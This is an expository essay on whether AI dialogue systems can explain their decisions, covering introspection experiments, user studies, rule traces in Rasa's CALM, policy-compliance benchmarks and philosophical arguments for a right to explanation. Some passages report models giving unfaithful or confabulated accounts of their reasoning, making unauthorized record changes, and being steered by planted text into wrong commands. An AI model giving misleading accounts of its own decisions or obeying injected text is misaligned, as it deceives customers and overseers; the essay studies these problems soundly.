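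Studies that train models to describe themselves disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small open models to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a source they had not trained on. But when each model was also trained on the same kind of data about the other, it predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, on questions about internal computations, a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, including more capable ones.

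The two findings may be compatible. An outsider with enough examples can learn how a model behaves, whereas its internal values are accessible only to the model itself or to researchers with the weights. The 2025 paper also notes that models often can't explain themselves until they are trained to. A bank that uses an ordinary commercial model shouldn't assume the model can do this.

### Noticing a planted concept

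Lindsey looked for self-knowledge by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. To get a vector for text in capital letters, for instance, he recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the injection.

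Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. He calls the ability highly unreliable. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept. Its description of the injected thought as "overly intense" may have been embellishment.

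A self-explanation would have to meet four conditions to count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria. It must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different explanation. That dependence must run through the model's internals, not through its reading of its own earlier replies. The model must also have registered the state in some way before putting it into words, though Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

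Another of his experiments is closer to the customer's question. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if it were the model's own reply. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model described the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The experiment also made the model claim an intention that he had planted.

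Later work has reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms with several prompts. A version of the model without the later stages of training claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been an injection. The model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms at 7.3%, so ordinary training may suppress some accurate reports. Models did worse and raised more false alarms when the prompt simply asked whether they noticed anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found evidence of introspection in open models after controlling for a general tendency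 to answer yes, but the results depended heavily on the prompt.

Noticing a foreign vector is much easier than explaining a decision. To explain a cancellation faithfully, the model would have to identify which of many ordinary influences had mattered, and none of these experiments requires it to do that.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Kim and colleagues tested how explanations affect readers in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Palod and colleagues ran a smaller study with 25 people in each of five groups. Their participants had finished high school and judged whether an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics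 were correct. The table gives the share of answers that people accepted:

| Study | What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
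| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why people accepted wrong answers so often. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and came without sources, 71.4% wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 28.2% if they saw one.

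People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One such explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. A more polished model would have avoided the contradiction but still given the wrong answer.

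Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between groups is around 7 points. The apparent harm of one-sided arguments (4 points) and the apparent benefit of two-sided ones (7 points) could both be due to chance.

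Participants in the same study also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83.0% of ratings favourable, and the reasoning traces did worst, with 56.5%. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards, while the traces were text the original model had generated before answering. Kim and colleagues found a similar confusion in interviews, where 9 of 16 people took ChatGPT's supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at its answer.

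Other experiments have found explanations helpful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When they saw a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%. The model's explanations also did better than ones by human experts. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not make people rely more on wrong answers, and participants often used the evidence supplied to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

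These results conflict less if the effect of an explanation depends on whether readers can check it. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, and the fact-checkers had evidence in front of them. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't know the facts and didn't look them up. A bank's customer may be in either position. If the assistant tells her that it cancelled the card because she reported it stolen, she can scroll up and see that she wrote "lost". If it says the reason was an unusual pattern of payments, she has no way to check.

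### Is a self-explanation a confabulation?

Psychologists use the word confabulation for a false account that someone gives without meaning to deceive, typically to fill a gap in memory. Critics apply the term to the reasons language models give for their decisions. They argue that a model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and that its training favours text people find coherent and helpful. On this view, nothing in either process ties the reasons to what caused the decision, so they can be correct only by luck. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, warns that people who mistake such rationalizations for the causes will trust a system too much and fail to notice when it goes wrong.

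The arithmetic case and the omitted hints fit this argument well, but its last step is too strong. Lindsey's planted-word experiment shows that a model's report can depend on its earlier internal state, and the small advantage that models have in explaining themselves is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the reasons a model gives are loosely connected to the causes of its replies, and that readers can't tell from the text how close the connection is in a given case.

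One reply is that people also often reconstruct their reasons after the fact, and others accept those reasons if they are good enough. Brophy similarly proposes that a system's reasons should count as "sound confabulation" if they justify the output in terms that people can understand and assess, whatever produced it. The comparison with people doesn't make a false account true, though whether machines should meet the same standard as human decision-makers is a separate moral question. People who give a reason also come under pressure to act on it next time, because others remember what they said. GPT-5.2 cited a principle against taking active measures but dropped it when the sexes changed, and nobody in a separate conversation could have held it to that principle.

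A further weakness of Brophy's standard is that it can leave an auditor unable to detect unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant cancels cards more readily when customers write in broken English. Each customer whose card was cancelled did report it lost, and the bank's terms allow cancellation, so every explanation is sound. The auditor could read thousands of these explanations and never find the pattern.

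The other reply is that an explanation is useful if it predicts behaviour, whether or not it describes the mechanism. This reply is stronger because predictions can be tested and users often want to know what would change the outcome. But outsiders' explanations predicted behaviour nearly as well as the models' own. They probably succeed because models mostly decide for ordinary reasons that anyone could guess. If so, such explanations are least reliable when a model has decided for an odd reason, which is when a customer most needs one.

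Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, or using them to put the results of more faithful methods into plain words. They add that an unfaithful explanation isn't safe to act on, and that a model can distort a correct technical finding when rewording it, so somebody has to check the new wording against the finding. An engineer can at least use a self-explanation to decide which reruns to try, such as one without the customer's report of a loss.

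## Dialogue systems in which written rules choose the action

When rules in code choose a dialogue system's action, the software can log each rule as it runs. If a bank transfer fails, staff can use the log to tell the customer why, and they don't need to ask a language model about a decision it didn't make. When Bocklisch and colleagues designed CALM at Rasa, one of their stated goals was that a developer should be able to explain, at any time, why the system responded as it did. Their paper gives enough detail to check how far CALM meets that goal, although it is a company's account of its own product.

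### How CALM handles a message

For each task, such as sending money, a developer writes a flow, which is a list of steps. The shortest version of a money transfer has three steps: get the recipient, get the amount and start the transfer. The flow contains nothing about how customers talk. It refers only to named fields, which Rasa calls slots. When a message arrives, CALM does the following:

1. The language model reads the conversation so far, the flows and the state of the fields, and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three of them.
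2. The dialogue manager, an ordinary program, validates the commands and updates its record of the conversation.
3. If the customer has corrected herself, interrupted the task or written something unclear, the program adds a repair pattern, a ready-made flow for that situation.
4. The program runs the current flow deterministically until it needs something else from the customer.

These examples from the paper show what the model produces:

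| Message | Commands |
|---|---|
| "I want to transfer $55 to John" | StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John), SetSlot(amount, 55) |
| "card" | Clarify(freeze_card, unfreeze_card, cancel_card) |
| "sadly", in reply to a question about travelling in economy class | SetSlot(economy_class, true) |
| "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | SetSlot(amount, 45), StartFlow(check_balance) |

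"Sadly" means yes only because of the question before it, so a classifier that looks at one message at a time would probably miss that. In the last example, the program puts the balance check on top of the unfinished transfer, completes the check, and then returns to the transfer.

The model's commands can start flows and fill fields, but they can't change or delete the steps of a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user can't override the business logic by planting text to hijack the model. This is true of the rules, but planted text could still lead the model to output a valid command with the wrong recipient, and the program would process it like any other.

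A test of CALM compared two versions of an assistant for a travel rewards bank account, one built with CALM and GPT-4 and the other with the older intent-based method. The CALM version passed 68 of 71 test conversations (95.8%), and the intent-based version passed 34 (47.9%). The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 compared with 1,713).

Bocklisch and colleagues advise readers not to rely too much on these numbers. They concede that lines of code are a crude measure of effort, and they leave tests of other models and of systems in real use to future work. They also used the 71 conversations as a guide while building both versions, so neither version was tested on unfamiliar ones. The most important limit for explanation is that the conversations varied what customers did but not how they phrased it. Handling phrasing is the model's main job in CALM, so the test gives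 little information about how often the model gets it wrong. No one tested whether the system's behaviour was easy to explain.

### A refused transfer, step by step

The paper also contains a longer transfer flow that checks the customer's funds. Suppose she has $40 in her account and asks to send $55 to John. The software could keep a rule trace, a record of which rules in code fired, on which recorded facts and in which order. For this flow, it would look roughly like this:

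| Step | What the software does | Recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts the commands | Task: transfer; recipient: John; amount: 55 |
| 2 | Skips the questions about recipient and amount | Both fields are full |
| 3 | Runs the funds check | Sufficient funds: false |
| 4 | Takes the branch for insufficient funds | Sufficient funds: false |
| 5 | Sends the prepared text for that branch | Name of the text |
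| 6 | Clears the amount and the result of the check | Both fields are empty |
| 7 | Asks how much she wants to send | Amount: empty |

If she asks why the bank won't send the money, steps 3 and 4 contain the answer. That answer is causal as well as plausible, because running the same code on the same facts would produce the same refusal, and with a positive result in step 3 the system would have asked for her confirmation. If she asks why the assistant is asking for the amount again after she gave it, the answer is in step 6.

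That step also erases the two facts that led to the refusal, the amount and the failed check. If the bank stored only the final state of the conversation, its record would show just an unfinished transfer to John. To be able to explain the refusal, the bank has to log every step as it happens.

She might also ask what amount would have gone through. The flow calls the funds check by name but doesn't contain its formula, so the trace shows this amount only if the check logs how it reached its result. If the check only compares the amount with the balance, she can send up to $40. If it also subtracts pending payments or uses a fraud model, the limit may be different, and a limit that depends on a fraud model may be as hard to explain as any other prediction. No trace will contain the bank's reasons for refusing overdrafts, which are a matter of policy and have to come from a person at the bank.

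### Where the trace stops

The model supplied the amount of 55 at the start of the trace. Suppose the customer had written "$5.50" and the model had output 550. Every later step would be correct, and the bank could show that it had followed its rules, even though the amount was wrong. This kind of error is less likely in a completed transfer, because the flow asks the customer to confirm even when all the fields are full. But it asks only after the funds check, so a refused customer might never see the amount. To find out why the model produced 550, an engineer would have to use reruns or attribution.

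The trace may also leave out which flows the model could choose. When an assistant has too many flows to fit in the context, CALM compares the latest message with the description of each flow, using vectors that represent their meanings. It shows the model only the k most similar flows, so the model can't start any others. If a customer describes her lost wallet and then types "cancel it" in a second message, the comparison uses only those two words, and it might select flows for cancelling subscriptions or recurring payments instead of the one she needs.

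Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20 in their experiments. The assistant they describe has only 14 flows, so if they measured this on that assistant, the top 20 would always have included every flow. An operator can easily log the selected flows and their similarity scores. The operator could then see when the right flow was missing from the list, but not why it ranked so low.

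The trace contains the name of the prepared reply, but the customer may have received a reworded version. In the paper's example, the optional rephrasing component improves "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" by changing it to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." The same component could turn a message about insufficient funds into "You can't send money to John", which gives the customer the wrong reason and might lead her to look for a problem with John's account. The bank could store both versions for comparison, or switch the component off for refusals.

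### A short list of commands

CALM's model can output only seven kinds of command. In the 14-flow assistant, it has 18 single commands: it can start any of 14 tasks, cancel the current one, respond to small talk, look something up or hand over to a person. It can also ask the user to clarify which of two or three tasks they mean, with 91 possible questions for two tasks and 364 for three. Values such as names and amounts are not limited to a fixed list, but they usually appear word for word in the conversation.

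A fixed list of this size makes contrastive questions manageable. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant started a cancellation rather than a freeze can read off the probability of each command, or rerun the conversation 50 times and count how often each one appears. She doesn't have to judge whether two differently worded paragraphs mean the same thing, because the developer decided which actions count as different when writing the list. She can also change the customer's wording and see at once whether the command changes.

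This advantage disappears when the model chooses to look something up. CALM then searches a collection of documents and may use a language model to write an answer from the results. In that case the reply is free text again, and only the decision to search comes from the short list.

### Doing without the language model

A developer can try to close the gap at the start of the trace by not using a language model to interpret messages. In *DAISY*, Wahde and Virgolin (2023) describe their dialogue manager as transparent by design. DAISY matches each message against written patterns and then runs a sequence of simple operations on a database. For "Which is the largest city in France?", it finds all cities, keeps those in France, sorts them by population, takes the first and gives its name.

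Each operation includes a template for describing itself in words, such as "I retrieved all items in the city category". If the user asks for an explanation, DAISY joins these descriptions into an exact account of which operations took place, unlike a language model's account of its own answer. A non-expert can also teach DAISY a new sequence of operations in fairly ordinary sentences, and the system can propose a more general version, such as one that works for any country.

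The price is coverage. A purely pattern-based DAISY can't answer a question worded differently from its patterns. Wahde and Virgolin therefore added a neural network that matched paraphrases to known patterns before they tested it, so the version they tested was not interpretable throughout. On a collection of requests to an in-car assistant, they compared it with DF-Net, a neural dialogue system from 2020:

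| System | Share of the details it gave that were correct | Share of the expected details it gave |
|---|---|---|
| DAISY with paraphrase matching | 92.3% | 32.1% |
| DF-Net | 68.3% | 57.6% |

DAISY gave far fewer wrong details than DF-Net but left out two thirds of the information users should have received. Part of that shortfall comes from the experiment's design, because Wahde and Virgolin taught DAISY only one example for each of three kinds of request, while DF-Net had learned from the whole training collection. They acknowledge that a precisely fair comparison is hard to design. More teaching would narrow the gap but would take human work, and a current language model would probably perform better than DF-Net did.

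Neural matching adds to the problem, as one of their failures shows. A user asked for an Indian restaurant in the north of the city. The network matched the word "restaurant" to a place called Restaurant Alimentum, and DAISY described the place as a moderately priced restaurant serving modern European food. Without approximate matching, DAISY said that it didn't understand. Wahde and Virgolin argue that DAISY's explanation makes up for such misunderstandings by showing what it looked up. The user could see that DAISY had looked up the wrong restaurant, but not why the network had made that match. CALM's trace has the same limitation.

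### The same rule in code and in a prompt

Many operators give the model the rules as text instead of writing them in code. Suppose a bank requires the assistant to check a customer's identity before it changes her address. If the rule is in code, the software tests whether her identity has been checked before it makes the change, and the log records the result. If the rule is in the prompt, the log shows that the model was given the rule and whether it checked her identity. It doesn't show whether the rule affected what the model did, but an engineer can test that by rerunning the conversation without the rule.

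It is easier to measure how often models follow such sentences. The best-known test is τ-bench, in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the assistant, which has tools and a written policy. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and reported that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. The paper also proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the share of tasks that an assistant completes in all of k attempts. For an online shop, GPT-4o completed fewer than 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts (pass^8).

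Scores are now much higher. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail* list Claude Opus 4.6 first on the second version of the test, with 99.3% in telecom support and 91.9% in retail. Developers reported all 30 of the telecom results themselves. Single-attempt scores can also overstate a system's reliability. A rule in code gives the same result each time on the same facts, but an assistant with a 90% chance of success on every task would succeed in all of eight independent attempts on only 43% of tasks.

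The tests themselves have had errors. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model developer's report, notes that some official answers in the airline section were wrong and that it used a corrected version. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined the airline section of the third version, which fixed earlier mistakes. They had language models judge which of the airline's rules the simulated customers tried to get around. Depending on the judge, only 31% or 46% of the rules had enough tasks in which a customer tried to get around them. An assistant could therefore score very well without ever facing a customer who wanted it to break one of the other rules.

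Results are much lower when the policy is scattered over many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a banking version with roughly 700 documents. The best scores were 25.5% when the assistant had to find the right documents itself and 39.7% when it received them in the prompt, as reproduced in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026). *Learning on the Job* (2026) still cited these as the published frontier results in July 2026, though newer models existed by then.

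These scores include failures other than disobedience, so they don't measure how often a system broke its rules. About 23% of the failures came from poor searches and hasty assumptions, about 5% from doing things in the wrong order, and 4% from believing a customer's claim without checking it. Each task also needs nine or ten tool calls on average, and a single wrong call can spoil the result.

### Right result, wrong procedure

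A check of the final database misses some violations. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two assistants that file the same dispute over an unauthorized payment. American rules require the bank in this case to tell the customer that she must confirm her complaint in writing, and where to send it. One assistant tells her and the other doesn't, but the two database records are identical.

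Seven models each handled 120 simulated cases in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. They reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but did so while following the required procedure in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. The best model did both in 21.7% of its runs.

The grading was strict, since one violation of any severity failed a run. Another language model made most of the negative judgments, but it doesn't seem to have been too harsh. The figures for 120 conversations that an expert also graded imply that the model passed 33 and the expert passed 27, although the researchers had used those same conversations to refine the model. Checks written in code give a firmer minimum for the failure rate. Of the 582 runs with the right result, 137 (about 24%) failed at least one of these checks, though 47 of those 137 involved a single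 insurance rule about the order of steps. None of the seven models tested was among the strongest available by October 2026. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped to fund the work and employs one of its authors.

In the standard set-up, the model could only draft an action, and code submitted it after the customer had confirmed the details. Yu and colleagues also graded GPT-5.4 in a set-up where the model submitted the action itself. It got both the result and the procedure right in 20.8% of runs when code submitted the action, and in 0.8% when the model did. Almost all of that difference came from checks on the submission itself. When Yu and colleagues left those checks out of the grading, the 0.8% rose to 18.3%. The code enforced the order of drafting, confirming and submitting, but it did little to improve the notices and explanations that the model still had to give in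 its own words.

### Which step the code controls

Lim and colleagues directly compared rules in code with rules in the prompt, using the banking tasks from τ-Knowledge and five of the lighter current models. One version of the assistant had only the standard prompt. A second had the standard prompt plus about 4,600 tokens of written procedures. In a third, code moved the conversation through phases such as verification and execution, and allowed only certain tools in each phase.

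On average, neither the written procedures nor the phases helped the assistant complete more tasks, and the phases made four of the five models worse. The written procedures reduced unauthorized changes (changes to the bank's records before an identity check), but only for models that were prone to them. The procedures were also more useful when the assistant had to search for its documents. Among the tasks that only one of the two versions completed, the version with written procedures completed 62.7% when the assistant had to search and 42.4% when it received the right documents in advance.

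The phases did not guarantee an identity check, because the code checked only whether the conversation was in the right phase. When it assigned the wrong phase, the model could make a change without verification. Lim and colleagues then attached the identity requirement to the tools that change the records. There were no unauthorized changes in 467 cases, and the assistant completed about as many tasks as before. They ran each task only once per setup, with one simulated customer, but the absence of unauthorized changes hardly depends on the sample, because the software will not execute a change unless the identity requirement is met.

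The condition is only as reliable as the facts it depends on. If the software marks a customer as verified when the bank's identity check succeeds, nothing the model writes can bypass the rule. But if the model fills in the "verified" field from the conversation, as CALM's model does with the economy-class field after "sadly", the rule trace will show a correctly applied rule even when the model has misinterpreted what the customer said.

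## When a person is owed an explanation

A rule trace can show that a bank's software applied a rule correctly, but whether the bank must let the customer see the trace is a moral question. The philosophers who discuss it write mostly about loans, jobs, medical care and welfare. Two invented cases involving a city's online assistant help test their arguments on dialogue systems. In one, a tenant applies for housing benefit and the assistant refuses it because his recorded income is above the limit. In the other, a visitor asks for the benefits office's Saturday hours. The assistant answers "nine to one", and she crosses town and finds it closed.

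### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model that rated its teachers, and the school system used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses this case to argue for a moral right to explanation.

She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept. Her argument then has these premises:

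1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means having a say in the rules, adapting their conduct to the rules, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected.
2. The interest is weighty when an institution is hierarchical and people can't realistically avoid it. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to keep to the rules.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
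4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection to premise 4 that evidence of unfairness would be enough, and easier to provide. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, all of which required a personality test, and was turned down for every one. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family and couldn't tell from a score alone that anything was wrong. They would need to know why the employer thought the test mattered for the job.

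The right covers two kinds of explanation, neither of which describes how a model arrived at a particular output. To object to a rule or a decision, people need a general description of the rule and the main reasons for it. To adapt their conduct, they need the rule and some knowledge of what generally helps people satisfy it, such as what helps borrowers repay loans. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free expert help. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received denial notices that mentioned only a "failure to cooperate". Before the automation, they could phone a caseworker and find out, for example, which signature was missing.

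Vredenburgh's best evidence that a general explanation can help individuals comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A woman might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The algorithm would treat her as having earned $500 every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and she would receive a bill. Once campaigners had publicized this method, people could contest such debts without a detailed account of their own case.

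In Australia, the mistake was in the rule itself. If a language model had recorded the tenant's yearly income as his monthly income, the published rule would be correct but wouldn't help him find the error. He would need to see the figure the system had used. Vredenburgh's right covers this only if the reasons for applying a rule include the recorded facts.

The right also depends on the stakes and doesn't apply when they are low. When they are high and the institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to comply with the rules. She allows more abstract explanations for benefits that people compete for, as long as all competitors are equally well placed to understand them. Housing benefit is an entitlement, so the tenant has a strong claim to know the income limit and the reason for it, and to get help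 from a person. The visitor has no such claim to learn why the assistant got the hours wrong. If Saturday had been her last chance to file an appeal, the stakes would have been much higher, but she would have needed a later deadline more than an explanation.

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to an explanation from businesses on trust. They reject the view that informed consent is complete once given, especially when a company later uses people's data for another purpose. Their argument could support a customer's claim to an explanation even from a company she could easily have avoided, which Vredenburgh's argument probably couldn't.

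### Objections to a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They distinguish a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that political power needs a justification citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and scientific policy.

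The tenant's case gives this objection some force. If a caseworker automatically decided every refused claim afresh, a mistaken refusal could be corrected without the tenant learning what had gone wrong. Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal, but an automatic review avoids that problem. The tenant would still want to know how much he can earn next year without losing the benefit, but he could find that in the regulations, provided they are public and clear.

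Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision is unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to ground a right. This argument is less convincing, because few people face a false criminal charge, yet everyone has a right to hear the charge against them. On Scanlon's account, a right depends on how widespread an interest is, not on how often someone violates it. Cases that only an explanation would reveal may also be more common with dialogue systems, because a model can misread a single message in a way that tests of the whole system don't detect.

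Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that self-advocacy alone can't ground a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may justify a detailed explanation in some cases. An explanation helps people defend their interests, they say, only if it is true and others can check it independently. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way, these requirements conflict with making accurate decisions. An experienced employer might choose worse candidates if she had to rely only on reasons that a rejected applicant could verify. This objection hardly affects the tenant, because the city set the income limit in advance and the opening hours are also fixed. It would matter more if he had asked the assistant which of several benefits would suit him best.

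### Accuracy instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that a medical system's demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent the disease from returning, but trials later proved them wrong. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's conclusion that explainability shouldn't take priority over accuracy in fields where people don't know the underlying causes. On this view, patients and doctors should get evidence that a system works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

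In the tenant's case, the city wrote the rule, so nobody needs to discover why an income above the limit disqualifies him. London's argument therefore gives the city no reason to withhold the explanation. The argument applies better to the interpretation step, because engineers have no theory that predicts how a model will read an unusual message. They may learn more from testing the model on thousands of messages than from an explanation of how it read one.

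Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, a system's accuracy isn't enough, because people often make the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time, and those who saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they mostly kept their own answer. In another study, recruiters put in less effort and chose worse candidates with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

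It is less clear that explanations would solve this problem. Buijsman concedes that common methods, such as scores for the importance of each input, have done little to improve people's decisions, but he finds more promise in explanations designed for a particular task. He also cites a study in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, and those who saw only its answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, however, explanations made participants accept more wrong answers.

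It is often unclear what "accuracy" means for a dialogue system. The visitor's question has a correct answer, so a tester could ask a thousand such questions and count the errors. Many other replies are harder to score. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that his income is above the limit and that he can apply again if it falls. Both statements are true, but the reply omits that he could have deducted his childcare costs. It would pass a check of each statement but fail a test of whether it helped the tenant. The choice of measure can change the verdict, as it did when Yu and colleagues graded the procedure as well as the result.

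A reply can also change the evidence about whether it was accurate. If the assistant tells people they probably don't qualify, some who would have been successful won't apply, and the city will never find out. An operator who offers accuracy in place of an explanation therefore has to state what it counted. Even then, a high average accuracy doesn't help a person who got a wrong answer.

### A double standard?

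Robinson (2024) summarizes a 2019 argument by Zerilli and colleagues that bias and motivated reasoning make people at least as inscrutable as AI, so the demand for explainable AI is overblown. When a caseworker refuses a claim, the tenant asks which policy she applied and which facts she relied on. An account of her brain activity would be useless to him. By the same standard, the city owes him the income limit and his recorded income, but not an attribution graph. This is a good argument against giving everyone an account of the model's internals.

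Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. This arguably applies to dialogue systems. A caseworker reads messages much as other people do, so the policy and the facts usually account for her decision. Software can make mistakes that nobody would expect of a person. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which took the full moon for an orange traffic light. A caseworker's odd habits also affect only the claims she handles, whereas a model's affect everyone who uses the assistant. The tenant can ask the caseworker for her reasons, but a model's explanation of its own reply may not reflect how it produced that reply.

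Vredenburgh also wants requirements for algorithms to be at least as strict as those for people, partly because she thinks explanations of algorithms can be produced with few resources. Engineers can fit a simple model to a complicated one and describe the simple one. That may work for a credit score, but it is much harder for free-form replies, where someone first has to decide which feature of the reply needs explaining.

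People also have to explain more when the policy and the facts don't account for what they did. If a caseworker approves one tenant and refuses another with the same circumstances, her superiors will want to know why. As Vredenburgh describes it, American discrimination law deals with hidden motives by looking for statistical patterns, and employers must justify their hiring practices if a pattern looks troubling, for example if a protected group's hiring rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. Suppose the city's assistant approved 60% of claims in fluent English and 45% of otherwise similar claims in broken English. The ratio would be 75%, which would call for a justification under the same standard. An auditor would need to know what in the system caused the difference, even if each refused tenant had received the policy and the facts.

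Buijsman, like Scott Robbins before him, holds that the decision needs explaining, so an opaque tool is acceptable if someone can explain the decision without relying on the tool. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with high scores. Employees assess the rest without its help, so a person can explain every rejection. The city could handle housing benefit the same way, but a tenant whose claim went to an employee might wait longer for his money because of the system's opaque score.

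### Explanations for the person and for the public

Suppose the city tells the tenant that he would have qualified if he earned €150 less a month. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the outcome. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk accepts that such explanations give people more power to get what they want, but objects that they also give the state more power over those people. The tenant might cut his working hours without knowing why the limit exists or whether some other change would have been enough. Pamuk is more worried about the algorithms that child-protection agencies use to assess risk. If an agency told parents that they could keep their child by moving to a new home, the parents would have little choice but to try, even if the advice made no sense to them.

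The city also has to decide which change to mention. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls this paternalism in the name of autonomy, because the decision-maker has to judge what is best for the person. To judge that well, the city would have to collect even more information about his life.

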